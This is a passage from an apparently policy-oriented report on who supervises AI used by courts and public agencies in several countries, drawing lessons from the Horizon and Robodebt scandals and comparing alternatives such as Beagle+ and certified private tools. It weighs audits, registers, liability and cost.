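That would be better, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Each High Court has an AI Committee of at least three judges, which approves the systems that lower courts may use, orders audits, reviews error reports, and inquires into violations. A complaint that moves up from a district court therefore goes from the court that used the system to the court that approved it. The university even proposes that appeals against a district court's decision on such complaints should go to the AI Committee itself, which has the most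 reason to think that the system it approved was a good choice.

Regulation 53 keeps every other legal remedy open. The university points out that this includes petitions to the High Courts and the Supreme Court to enforce constitutional rights, which no regulation could take away. The tenant can therefore still go to court, though the judges who would hear her case belong to the same courts that approve and promote these systems. The pool of judges is also small. According to the Supreme Court Observer, Justice P. S. Narasimha heads the committee that prepared the draft, and he also sat on the bench that condemned the four fabricated judgments. There was no conflict in that case, but there could be one if somebody challenged a tool the committee had approved. The senior Indian judges who know most about AI may often have to recuse themselves.

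A complaint needs evidence, and regulation 38 determines who can get it. Every system must have a technical, legal and ethical audit at least once a year. The audits must be in-house, and no code or data may leave the premises, though an outside expert might still be allowed to work in the building. The university doubts that court staff know enough about language models to do this well. It suggests using a list of vetted firms, as India's national auditor does, and distinguishing between reading the code and testing how the system behaves. Testing can reveal most errors without giving away any secrets.

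The Chief Justice of a High Court could also relax the audit rule for particular courts or systems, as long as the general principles still apply and the reasons are in writing. The national body would be notified within two weeks but would not have to consent.

The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução nº 615* (2025) lets outsiders see more. Under article 5, if there are signs that a system violates fundamental rights, the Brazilian bar association, the public prosecutors and other entitled bodies can see its impact assessment. They can also ask the council's national AI committee to consider requesting an audit. Article 12 gives the bar, the prosecutors and the public defenders access to audit reports and to the system's settings. Courts must report a harmful incident to the committee within 72 hours of identifying it.

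The right is limited because the bar can only ask the committee to consider requesting an audit. The bar, the prosecutors, the public defenders and two representatives of civil society sit on the committee and can speak but not vote. The voting members come from the council, the courts, the judges' schools and the judges' associations. The court or the committee can choose to have an outside audit. A tenant can read the published conclusions of an impact assessment, but she has to persuade one of the entitled bodies to petition for her. It is unclear whether any of this binds the Supreme Federal Court.

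The EU's AI Act puts the supervisor outside the court. The European Commission's *Article 74*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires each member state to name its data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions, to oversee high-risk AI in the justice system. Developers must give this supervisor full access to their documentation and their training and testing data. The supervisor can demand the source code only if it needs the code to check compliance and other tests have failed to settle the question. This is nearly the reverse of India's regulation 38.

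Under the same article, the supervisor may "in no way affect the independence of judicial authorities" or interfere with their judicial work. If it ordered a court to stop using a faulty summariser in the middle of 3,000 cases, that could count as interference or as routine product safety, and no court has decided which. The EU's Court of Justice has no such supervisor when it acts as a court.

Some governments have responded by keeping supervision of court AI inside the judiciary. According to Conventus Law, a Dutch draft law would give the task to the procurator general at the Supreme Court, who advises that court and is independent of ministers, and to the chair of the Council of State's administrative law division. Their enforcement powers would differ from the standard ones. These two already supervise data protection in judicial work, along with the board of another high court, according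 to the Raad voor de rechtspraak (2026), the Dutch council for the judiciary. The government consulted on the bill until 1 June (Digital Government, *Consultation on AI Act implementation bill now open*, 2026).

The procurator general would be an outsider when supervising a district court's system, but much less so when supervising the Supreme Court's. The bill also has the procurator general supervise the systems of the procurator general's own office, which is a clear case of judging one's own cause.

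Spain's draft law would give the job to the General Council of the Judiciary, according to CADE's *Spain advances draft law to implement EU AI Act*. The council appoints and disciplines judges but doesn't try cases. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, already lists it among the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the Act. This separation looks better than the Dutch one because the justice ministry and the regional governments supply most Spanish courts with their software, so the council would be checking others' work.

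| | India's draft | Brazil's Resolution 615 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who takes a complaint about a court's system | The court that used it, for banned uses only | The national council's AI committee, from the bar, prosecutors and similar bodies | A national supervisor, which may belong to the judiciary |
| Who audits | The courts, in-house, at least once a year | The courts and the committee; outsiders if either agrees | The supervisor may inspect and test |
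| Access to data and code | None for outside auditors off the premises | Reports and settings for the bar, prosecutors and defenders | Training data for the supervisor; code as a last resort |
| Status | Draft | In force since July 2025 | Applies to court systems from December 2027 |

AKOS is the source for the European date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory structures among the difficulties behind the changes. So the European model of outside review will remain largely unimplemented for another year.

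### Horizon

Two scandals, neither involving a language model, show what can happen when a state body holds the evidence about its own software. The first concerned Horizon, an accounting system run by the Japanese company Fujitsu, which Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed shortfalls in the accounts of people who ran local branches, the Post Office demanded the money from them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office brought about 700 of those prosecutions itself.

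In the Horizon cases, the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Independent judges and juries heard every contested case, as the rule against judging one's own cause requires, but they still convicted innocent people because Fujitsu held the evidence that defendants needed. It had the detailed transaction records and a log of known errors, while a branch manager had only a screen that showed a shortfall. Parliament had also just repealed a law that made prosecutors prove that a computer was working properly, so courts presumed that Horizon was reliable unless the defendant could point to a fault. Many managers later said the Post Office had told them that nobody else was having problems.

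In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to mention bugs he knew about. The lawyers for the people already convicted did not see that advice until 2020.

The correction came almost entirely from outside the Post Office. Computer Weekly reported the complaints of seven managers in 2009. Members of Parliament pressed the Post Office into hiring forensic accountants in 2012, but the Post Office ended their work in 2015. Then 555 managers sued with money from a commercial litigation funder. In December 2019, twenty years after Horizon was first installed, the High Court ruled that bugs in the system had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. During the trial the Post Office had itself invoked the rule against bias, asking the judge, Peter Fraser, to stand down because he had ruled against it at an earlier stage. Fraser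 refused, and the Court of Appeal refused to hear a challenge.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in the Post Office Horizon scandal in April 2021. By January 2024 courts had overturned about a hundred, a little over a tenth of the total. A television drama that month caused such anger that Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in May. Case-by-case appeals had been working, but at that pace many of the victims would have died before their convictions were overturned.

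### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong more quickly and on a larger scale. From 2015, and much more widely from 2016, the government used software to look for benefit overpayments. The software took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The year's income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. The software counted A$500 of income in each fortnight for which the student had truthfully reported none, and calculated a debt. The student then had to disprove it with payslips that could be years old.

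The software did what its designers intended, and the arithmetic was correct. The error was a legal one, since an average does not show what anybody earned in a particular fortnight. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that the method was inconsistent with the law. A royal commission reported this history in July 2023 and also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The Ombudsman was an outside reviewer but depended on the departments for the facts, and its 2017 report on the scheme did not address whether it was legal.

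People could also appeal to an independent tribunal. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on it, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department accepted the rulings for the people concerned but went on sending letters to everybody else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the department did not appeal to a level where the ruling would have become public. In 2019 a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, sued with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, and the department recalculated her debt as zero before a judge could rule on it.

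A second legal aid client, Deanna Amato, got the government to concede in November 2019 that her debt was unlawful. That was almost five years after the internal advice and more than two years after Carney's first ruling. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

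### How far ordinary software resembles AI

A court's language model has much in common with both systems. The institution sees thousands of cases, while each person sees only their own. Officials tend to believe the machine, and anyone who disagrees has to explain what went wrong inside it. In Australia, the department could also end a test case that threatened its system by giving that one person what they wanted. A court could do the same by granting the tenant a new hearing and never ruling on the summariser.

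A language model's errors are in some ways harder to discover than those of Horizon and Robodebt. Those systems led to demands for money, so the victims knew something was wrong even when they couldn't prove it. A litigant whose best argument was left out of a summary receives an ordinary judgment against her, which may not reveal the omission. There is also no log of known errors like Horizon's unless somebody tests the model and records its mistakes. Testers may find no faulty line of code, only that the model leaves out handwritten pages too often.

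But a tendency can be easier to demonstrate than a bug. If the court has kept the same version of the model, the instructions and the tenant's file, an expert can run the file through the model 1,000 times and count how many summaries omit the heating. A count of 620 would be powerful evidence that the model tends to omit it, and a count of 5 would be powerful evidence that it rarely does. The Horizon claimants needed years of litigation to get that kind of evidence, and most never had it at their own trials.

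A court also has weaker motives to hide its model's errors. The Post Office and the Australian government were collecting money, while a court earns nothing by misreading a tenant's letter. It would still want to protect its reputation and avoid the work of reopening cases. There would probably be less deliberate concealment than in either scandal, but perhaps just as much reluctance to look for errors.

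A company can retire a model version within months, and then nobody can rerun it to check for errors. A court that holds the weights can keep every version it has used, so it can preserve the evidence better than any customer of a commercial service. But the court also has the most to lose from that evidence. Brazil's resolution requires courts to keep, where necessary, the datasets behind each important version of a system they develop, for only a year after the data fall out of use. That may be too short, since ten years passed between the first installations of Horizon and the first press report about it.

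In both scandals, the courts that made the final decision, the High Court on Horizon and the Federal Court on the averaging formula, had no part in creating the system they were judging. Victims who got that far therefore had a judge with no stake in the answer. If the courts themselves own the faulty system, and the country's highest court chose it, there may be no such judge.

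## What could the state do instead, or do to make its own model safer?

The state can help people with AI without owning a model. It can fund an independent service, buy a system under a strict contract, certify private tools, publish the law in a form that any model can use, or give the work to a public body separate from the courts. In most of these arrangements, somebody harmed by a wrong answer could complain to a judge with no stake in the system.

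### Beagle+, an independent service

Beagle+ is the best documented of these alternatives. People's Law School, a non-profit in British Columbia that explains the law to the public, relaunched its older chatbot as Beagle+ in February 2024, using a language model from OpenAI. The chatbot retrieves passages from the School's websites, which staff write and volunteer lawyers check. It now runs on ChatGPT-5.4, according to People's Law School's *Beagle+*. It can explain people's rights and options, but it does not tell them what to do.

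People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) describes the results of testing seven versions of its chatbot before launch on 42 difficult questions from real people. The School included eight questions that the chatbot's source websites did not answer, to see whether it would go beyond them. Three lawyers rated each answer for safety, meaning legal accuracy on points that affect someone's rights, and for how much it helped the person take a next step.

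The School ran two of the versions on the same day with the same instructions and settings but different models. GPT-3.5 gave 35 safe answers and GPT-4 gave 41. In a later comparison, moving from GPT-4 to GPT-4-turbo raised the number of "very valuable" answers from 10 to 25. These samples are small, but they suggest that a non-profit with good web pages gains a lot from a better model, and that a public body gives up that gain if it insists on a weaker model of its own. Even the last version gave one "very unsafe" answer.

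People's Law School delayed the launch of its chatbot, Beagle+, until its own accuracy figure had risen from 70 to 99 per cent, which took ten months. The School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* (2025) reports that its lawyers then read every conversation and again found 99 per cent legally accurate. They corrected about half of the errors by editing the web pages and the rest by changing the chatbot's instructions. But the lawyers were checking their own organisation's work, and nobody outside it appears to have repeated the review.

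By January 2026 the chatbot had handled more than 15,000 conversations, and reviewing the flagged ones took about 0.4 of a full-time job, according to Citizen Portal's *Legal-tech panel lays out practical testing methods for AI* (2026). These figures are less certain because the page is a machine-written summary of a panel discussion. Based on the staffing Runyon recommends, building and running such a chatbot takes about 0.6 of a full-time job, or €36,000 a year if a full-time employee costs €60,000. The budget of GPT-NL, the Dutch public model, is €13.5 million, which is 375 times that yearly cost.

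The Law Foundation of British Columbia helped pay for Beagle+. It approved more than C$109 million in grants in 2025, including over C$13 million for legal education, according to its *Our Impact*. Most of the foundation's income is interest on money that lawyers hold in trust for their clients, so the School depends less on ministers than a government service does. But that income falls when interest rates fall.

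An independent service has no stake in a tenant's case or a carer's claim, and it can mention tribunal rulings that an agency would prefer to leave out. But people who are given wrong answers may struggle to get compensation. Moffatt won the case against Air Canada in the same province, but the tribunal based the airline's duty on a commercial relationship, whereas Beagle+ is free and carries a disclaimer. A small charity also could not pay many claims. The province's courts could at least hear such a claim without judging their own product.

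### Buying a system, or certifying other people's

Alaska's courts bought their probate chatbot, AVA, largely on their own terms. LawDroid built it with a grant from the National Center for State Courts, and the court controls the chatbot's documents and transcripts. The court tells users that it may publish the results of an outside audit. The model costs about half a cent per question. Court Leader's Advantage has published the shortened list of test questions, so anyone can try them on the chatbot.

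A stricter contract would also lock the model's version and require the supplier to give notice before changing it and to keep old versions so that an expert could rerun a disputed question. But someone has to enforce these terms, and the NYC Comptroller concluded that the city had managed MyCity and its contracts poorly. The city's technology office had asked for another $81 million in the 2026 budget, beyond the $100 million already spent.

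Buying does little for neutrality, because the court or agency still chooses the documents. It mainly gives the public a better model sooner.

The state could certify private tools instead of offering its own. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court set up a "sandbox" where new kinds of legal business can operate under supervision. The newsletter Actionable AI for Law reports that the sandbox has licensed Superlegal, which uses AI to review commercial contracts in under 24 hours for $117 each. A licensed lawyer signs off on every review, so clients can hold a specific professional responsible. The newsletter gives no error rate for the reviews.

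The fee would be small compared with the €4,680 a year at stake for the carer in the earlier example. But she would have to suspect the agency was wrong before she paid anyone, and a tenant in arrears may not have $117. Superlegal began with construction firms, which know they have a contract to check.

Certifying a chatbot that answers the public without a lawyer would be harder. The approval would apply to one version, which the company might replace within months. A regulator would have to retest after every significant change, using questions the company had not seen. Under Utah's arrangement, the court that licenses a tool could also later have to decide whether it was safe, which is a smaller form of the problem with a court running its own model.

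### Publishing the law for every model

People will keep asking commercial chatbots even if the state builds its own model, so the state can also improve the chatbots' answers by publishing better source material. For each rule, a model needs the current text, the date it took effect, the exceptions, the deadline and the right form. If courts have disagreed about the rule, the model also needs those rulings.

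ZüriCityGPT works like this, though it mostly answers questions about city services, not law. Liip, the private agency that built it, used pages that the city had already paid for. The better version scored 87 per cent in Liip's own evaluation.

The School's experience with Beagle+ also supports publishing. If better web pages corrected about half of Beagle+'s flagged conversations, those pages would probably have helped any other chatbot that used them.

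A state could publish test questions along with the law. *Experimenting with Legal AI Solutions* (2024) describes a set of 323 legal questions from laypeople, with answers vetted by legal experts. A benefits agency could publish a similar set for its own rules, including the awkward cases, which journalists or charities could use to compare the main chatbots every month.

The drawback is that nobody has to use the material the state publishes. A company can ignore it or retrieve an old copy from another site, and the state can't correct the chatbot's answer. Publishing also doesn't make anyone responsible for mistakes. It is still useful whichever other option the state chooses, because the state's own chatbot would need the same pages.

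### A public body outside the courts

Britain's GOV.UK Chat belongs to the Government Digital Service (GDS), which is separate from the courts and from the agencies whose guidance the chatbot uses. GDS does not appear to have published the chatbot's total cost.

If another body ran the chatbot, a court's judges could rule on the chatbot's errors without having chosen or promoted it. But the chatbot wouldn't necessarily be independent of the government. GDS answers to ministers and its chatbot restates the government's guidance, so the carer would still get only the agency's reading of the rules. A university or a body answerable to parliament would be further from ministers, but its chatbot would have the same problem if it used only the agency's pages.

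Finland's transport agency is developing an AI customer-service tool that other agencies might reuse. Sharing a supplier can lower the cost of a chatbot, but the Finnish Government's bill on automated advice, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2026), points out that each agency must still answer for the advice it gives.

### The options side by side

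| Option and example | Accuracy | Neutrality | Values | Liability | Independent review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State's own model (Apertus, GSJ) | Usually behind the best commercial models if trained from scratch; closer if adapted from a strong one | Weak where the state is a party | The state sets them and can publish them | Varies by country; no supplier to share it | Hardest, especially at a top court |
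| Bought system (AVA) | Strong model; short test list | The court still picks the documents | Split between the court and the supplier | Supplier may cover the court, which may not help the user | Good if the contract gives auditors access |
| Certified private tool (Superlegal) | No published error rate; a lawyer checks each review | Openly on the customer's side | The customer's interests, within the licence | The firm and its lawyer | The regulator, then the courts |
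| Published law (ZüriCityGPT) | Depends on the tool; 87% rated good in the better version | Many tools, with different leanings | Each operator's own | Whoever runs the tool, if anyone | Anyone can test; nobody has to |
| Independent service (Beagle+) | 99%, by its own lawyers | No stake in the case; depends on funders | The charity's | The charity, which has little money | Test set is public; no outside audit of the answers |
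| Separate public body (GOV.UK Chat) | 90%, by its own scoring | Outside the courts, inside the government | Follows official guidance | The state | Courts have no stake in it |

Beagle+ does best on neutrality and review, while a certified firm does best on liability. The state could combine them with published law at little extra cost, since both would use the same material. But none of these options suits a judge who needs help with sealed files. For that work, a model on the court's own machines remains a serious choice, and it is where the safeguards matter most.

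### Audits, registers and records

The state could have outsiders audit its model and publish the test questions and results. Nevada's courts let Duke University's law school audit their chatbot, and People's Law School published its test questions with the answers from every version of its chatbot, Beagle+. No court or agency appears to combine the two. Companies may later train their models on published questions, which would inflate the scores. The panel that discussed Beagle+ recommended keeping a main set private and sharing examples with trusted partners. Alternatively, an auditor could publish each year's questions after using them and write new ones for the next year.

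The state could publish a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools, as New York City has had to do since 2020. From the city's latest list, Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* picks out a youth department chatbot that gives only preset answers and averages 2,100 requests a day. MyCity's chatbot received about that many questions in two months of 2025. A "request" may be less than a full question, but the comparison would help a city decide where to spend money. But the same list describes HELIX, a health department tool, as answering staff's "general questions", which tells the public very little.

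New York State published its first register of AI use in 2026. Only 13 of its roughly 100 agencies reported AI that could directly affect the public (Zou, 2026, *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*). The other agencies may have nothing to report, or may have read the vague guidelines in their own favour, and we can't tell which from a register that relies on agencies' own reports. Brazil is stricter, requiring courts to register high-risk systems before they start developing them.

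The state could let people save their conversations with its chatbot. Since 1 May 2023, the Finnish Ministry of Justice's *Laki digitaalisten palvelujen tarjoamisesta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023) has required this of agencies that give advice through a chatbot. An earlier draft would have made the agency store the exchange so that somebody could check an individual conversation later. A presentation on Hankeikkuna (2025), the Finnish government's project site, explains that commenters raised problems with personal data and with identifying users, and that the drafters decided letting people save their own copy protected them enough.

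This works for someone like Moffatt, who kept a screenshot. It doesn't help the carer, who had no reason in March to think the answer was wrong and so no reason to save it. A user's own copy is also easy to alter. An agency could solve both problems by storing the exchange under a random reference number and giving the user that number, which would identify the conversation but not the person.

### Binding answers, a separate reviewer and a human to ask

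No country appears to have a general rule that binds the state to its chatbots' answers. In Finland, the government accepts that people are entitled to expect correct advice from an agency, whatever technology it uses. But it also holds that unlawful advice can't create a protected expectation, so the state would not have to honor an entitlement that a chatbot made up. Finnish courts have mostly treated giving advice as not an exercise of public power, which makes it hard to recover purely financial losses from bad advice.

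In 2023 a working group of Finland's justice ministry proposed that public bodies should pay for financial losses caused by wrong information. The government left this out of its 2026 bill, arguing that a special rule would fragment the law on damages and would not advance the wider use of AI. The bill, meant to take effect in January 2027, would instead make agencies assess likely errors before launch, correct them promptly afterwards, and name the people responsible, who could face criminal liability as officials. A careless official might then be punished without the carer receiving any compensation.

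No public institution seems to offer an appeal to a reviewer who does not use the model, either. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention after some fully automated decisions, but the person who intervenes may use the same software. A court could begin by sending a sample of appeals, one in 20, to a judge who reads only the original file. If that judge finds many more omissions than colleagues who read the model's summary first, the difference shows how much judges miss when they rely on the same model. Only the sampled appeals would take longer.

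Access to a person is the easiest of these to promise. Finnish law already requires agencies with chatbots to offer a human contact, and the government would keep that duty. But neither the 2023 law nor the bill requires the human service to be as good or as quick as the chatbot, and staff cuts make that harder to achieve. Finland's tax administration answered about 1.7 million calls in 2024, and its benefits agency, Kela, answered about 2.2 million. The government hopes automated advice will maintain the level of service despite the cuts.

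An auditor could check whether the two routes are equal by putting the same questions to the chatbot and the helpline, then publishing both error rates and waiting times. The nearest existing comparison is weak because the people and the problems were different. Beagle+ got 79 per cent positive feedback in 2024, while Canadians in a national survey found legal professionals helpful 77 per cent of the time.

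*When courts meet GenAI* (Butler, 2026) describes how a team in Alaska's courts tried to sort litigants' uses of AI into traffic-light categories. The team gave up because the same use could be safe in one case and risky in another. The court now trains clerks, librarians and self-help staff to talk to people who arrive with an AI-written draft, without endorsing the tool. A state can offer this training without running a model, and it helps people whichever chatbot they used.

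### How slowly safeguards arrive

New York City is a useful case because auditors checked it twice. In February 2023, state comptroller Tom DiNapoli found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). He recommended that the city adopt a unified framework, find the gaps in its existing policies, and fill them.

The follow-up audit came out on 27 August 2026. Smart Cities Dive reports that the city had only "partially implemented" all three. It had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and set up a steering committee. It had not finished its rules for approving AI tools, checking the quality of their data, monitoring accuracy and bias, or deciding what counts as acceptable use. McDonough adds that the city still had no complete inventory and no formal process for handling the public's concerns, and that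 some of its risk assessments were voluntary.

A 2025 law requires the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess tools and take complaints from the public. By the time of the follow-up, the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing more about the office's work.

The city launched its business chatbot later in 2023, after the first audit, and closed it two months before the April 2026 cut-off for the second. The chatbot was in service only between the first audit's advice and the city's partial adoption of it. If a public body launches a system and promises safeguards later, the system may close before the safeguards are in place. New York is only one city, and it changed mayors during this period, but DiNapoli reached a similar conclusion about state agencies in 2025.

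### When safeguards cost more than the system saves

Some Finnish agencies doubted that chatbots were worth the cost, even ones without a language model. In October 2025 the government asked 65 public organisations about their automated advice, and 15 gave substantive answers. Several said that maintenance took a lot of resources. One had dropped its chatbot because the benefits didn't justify the cost, and another was considering doing the same. Most of the chatbots in use could only give answers that staff had written in advance.

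Since 2023, Finnish agencies have had to check the content of automated advice beforehand, which rules out most uses of a language model. The check prevents hallucinations but leaves many ordinary questions unanswered. The immigration service closed its preset-answer chatbot, Kamu, in October 2024 because it no longer met customers' needs. A safeguard can therefore deprive the public of a better service as well as cost money, which is why the government now wants to replace the advance check with testing and monitoring.

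Whether a chatbot saves money depends on how many calls it replaces, as an example with invented figures shows. If an employee costs €60,000 a year and works 1,600 hours, an eight-minute phone call costs €5. If running the chatbot takes 0.6 of a full-time employee's time, it costs €36,000 a year and has to replace 7,200 calls to break even. If an outside audit adds €30,000 a year and handling records and complaints adds €15,000, it has to replace 16,200 calls.

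Kela would reach that number by avoiding less than 1 per cent of its calls. A small court might never reach it. Beagle+, which serves a whole province, has had about 7,500 conversations a year, and many of its users would not have phoned anyone. A chatbot also tends to replace short, simple calls, so the saving per call is probably below the average.

The objection is therefore much stronger for a small court with its own chatbot than for a large agency. Most of the extra €45,000 is a fixed cost, so ten courts that share one system and one audit would each pay far less. Sharing is less useful for systems that judges use, because an appeal court with the same model as the trial court is exposed to the same errors.

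Better tools are also reducing the work of testing and review. People's Law School began trying out AI-assisted review of its conversations in 2025, with lawyers still checking the AI's work. An Oregon project that matches callers to lawyers reran its roughly 400 test cases in about half an hour. People still need to check automatic scores, particularly if the same model writes the answers and scores them.

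If a public body leaves out the safeguards, the people it serves still pay for its errors. In the earlier example, an out-of-date page cost 100 carers €351,000 a year, and the agency's accounts would not show this as a loss. A public body that can't afford to find such mistakes would do better to publish accurate pages and fund somebody else to answer people's questions.
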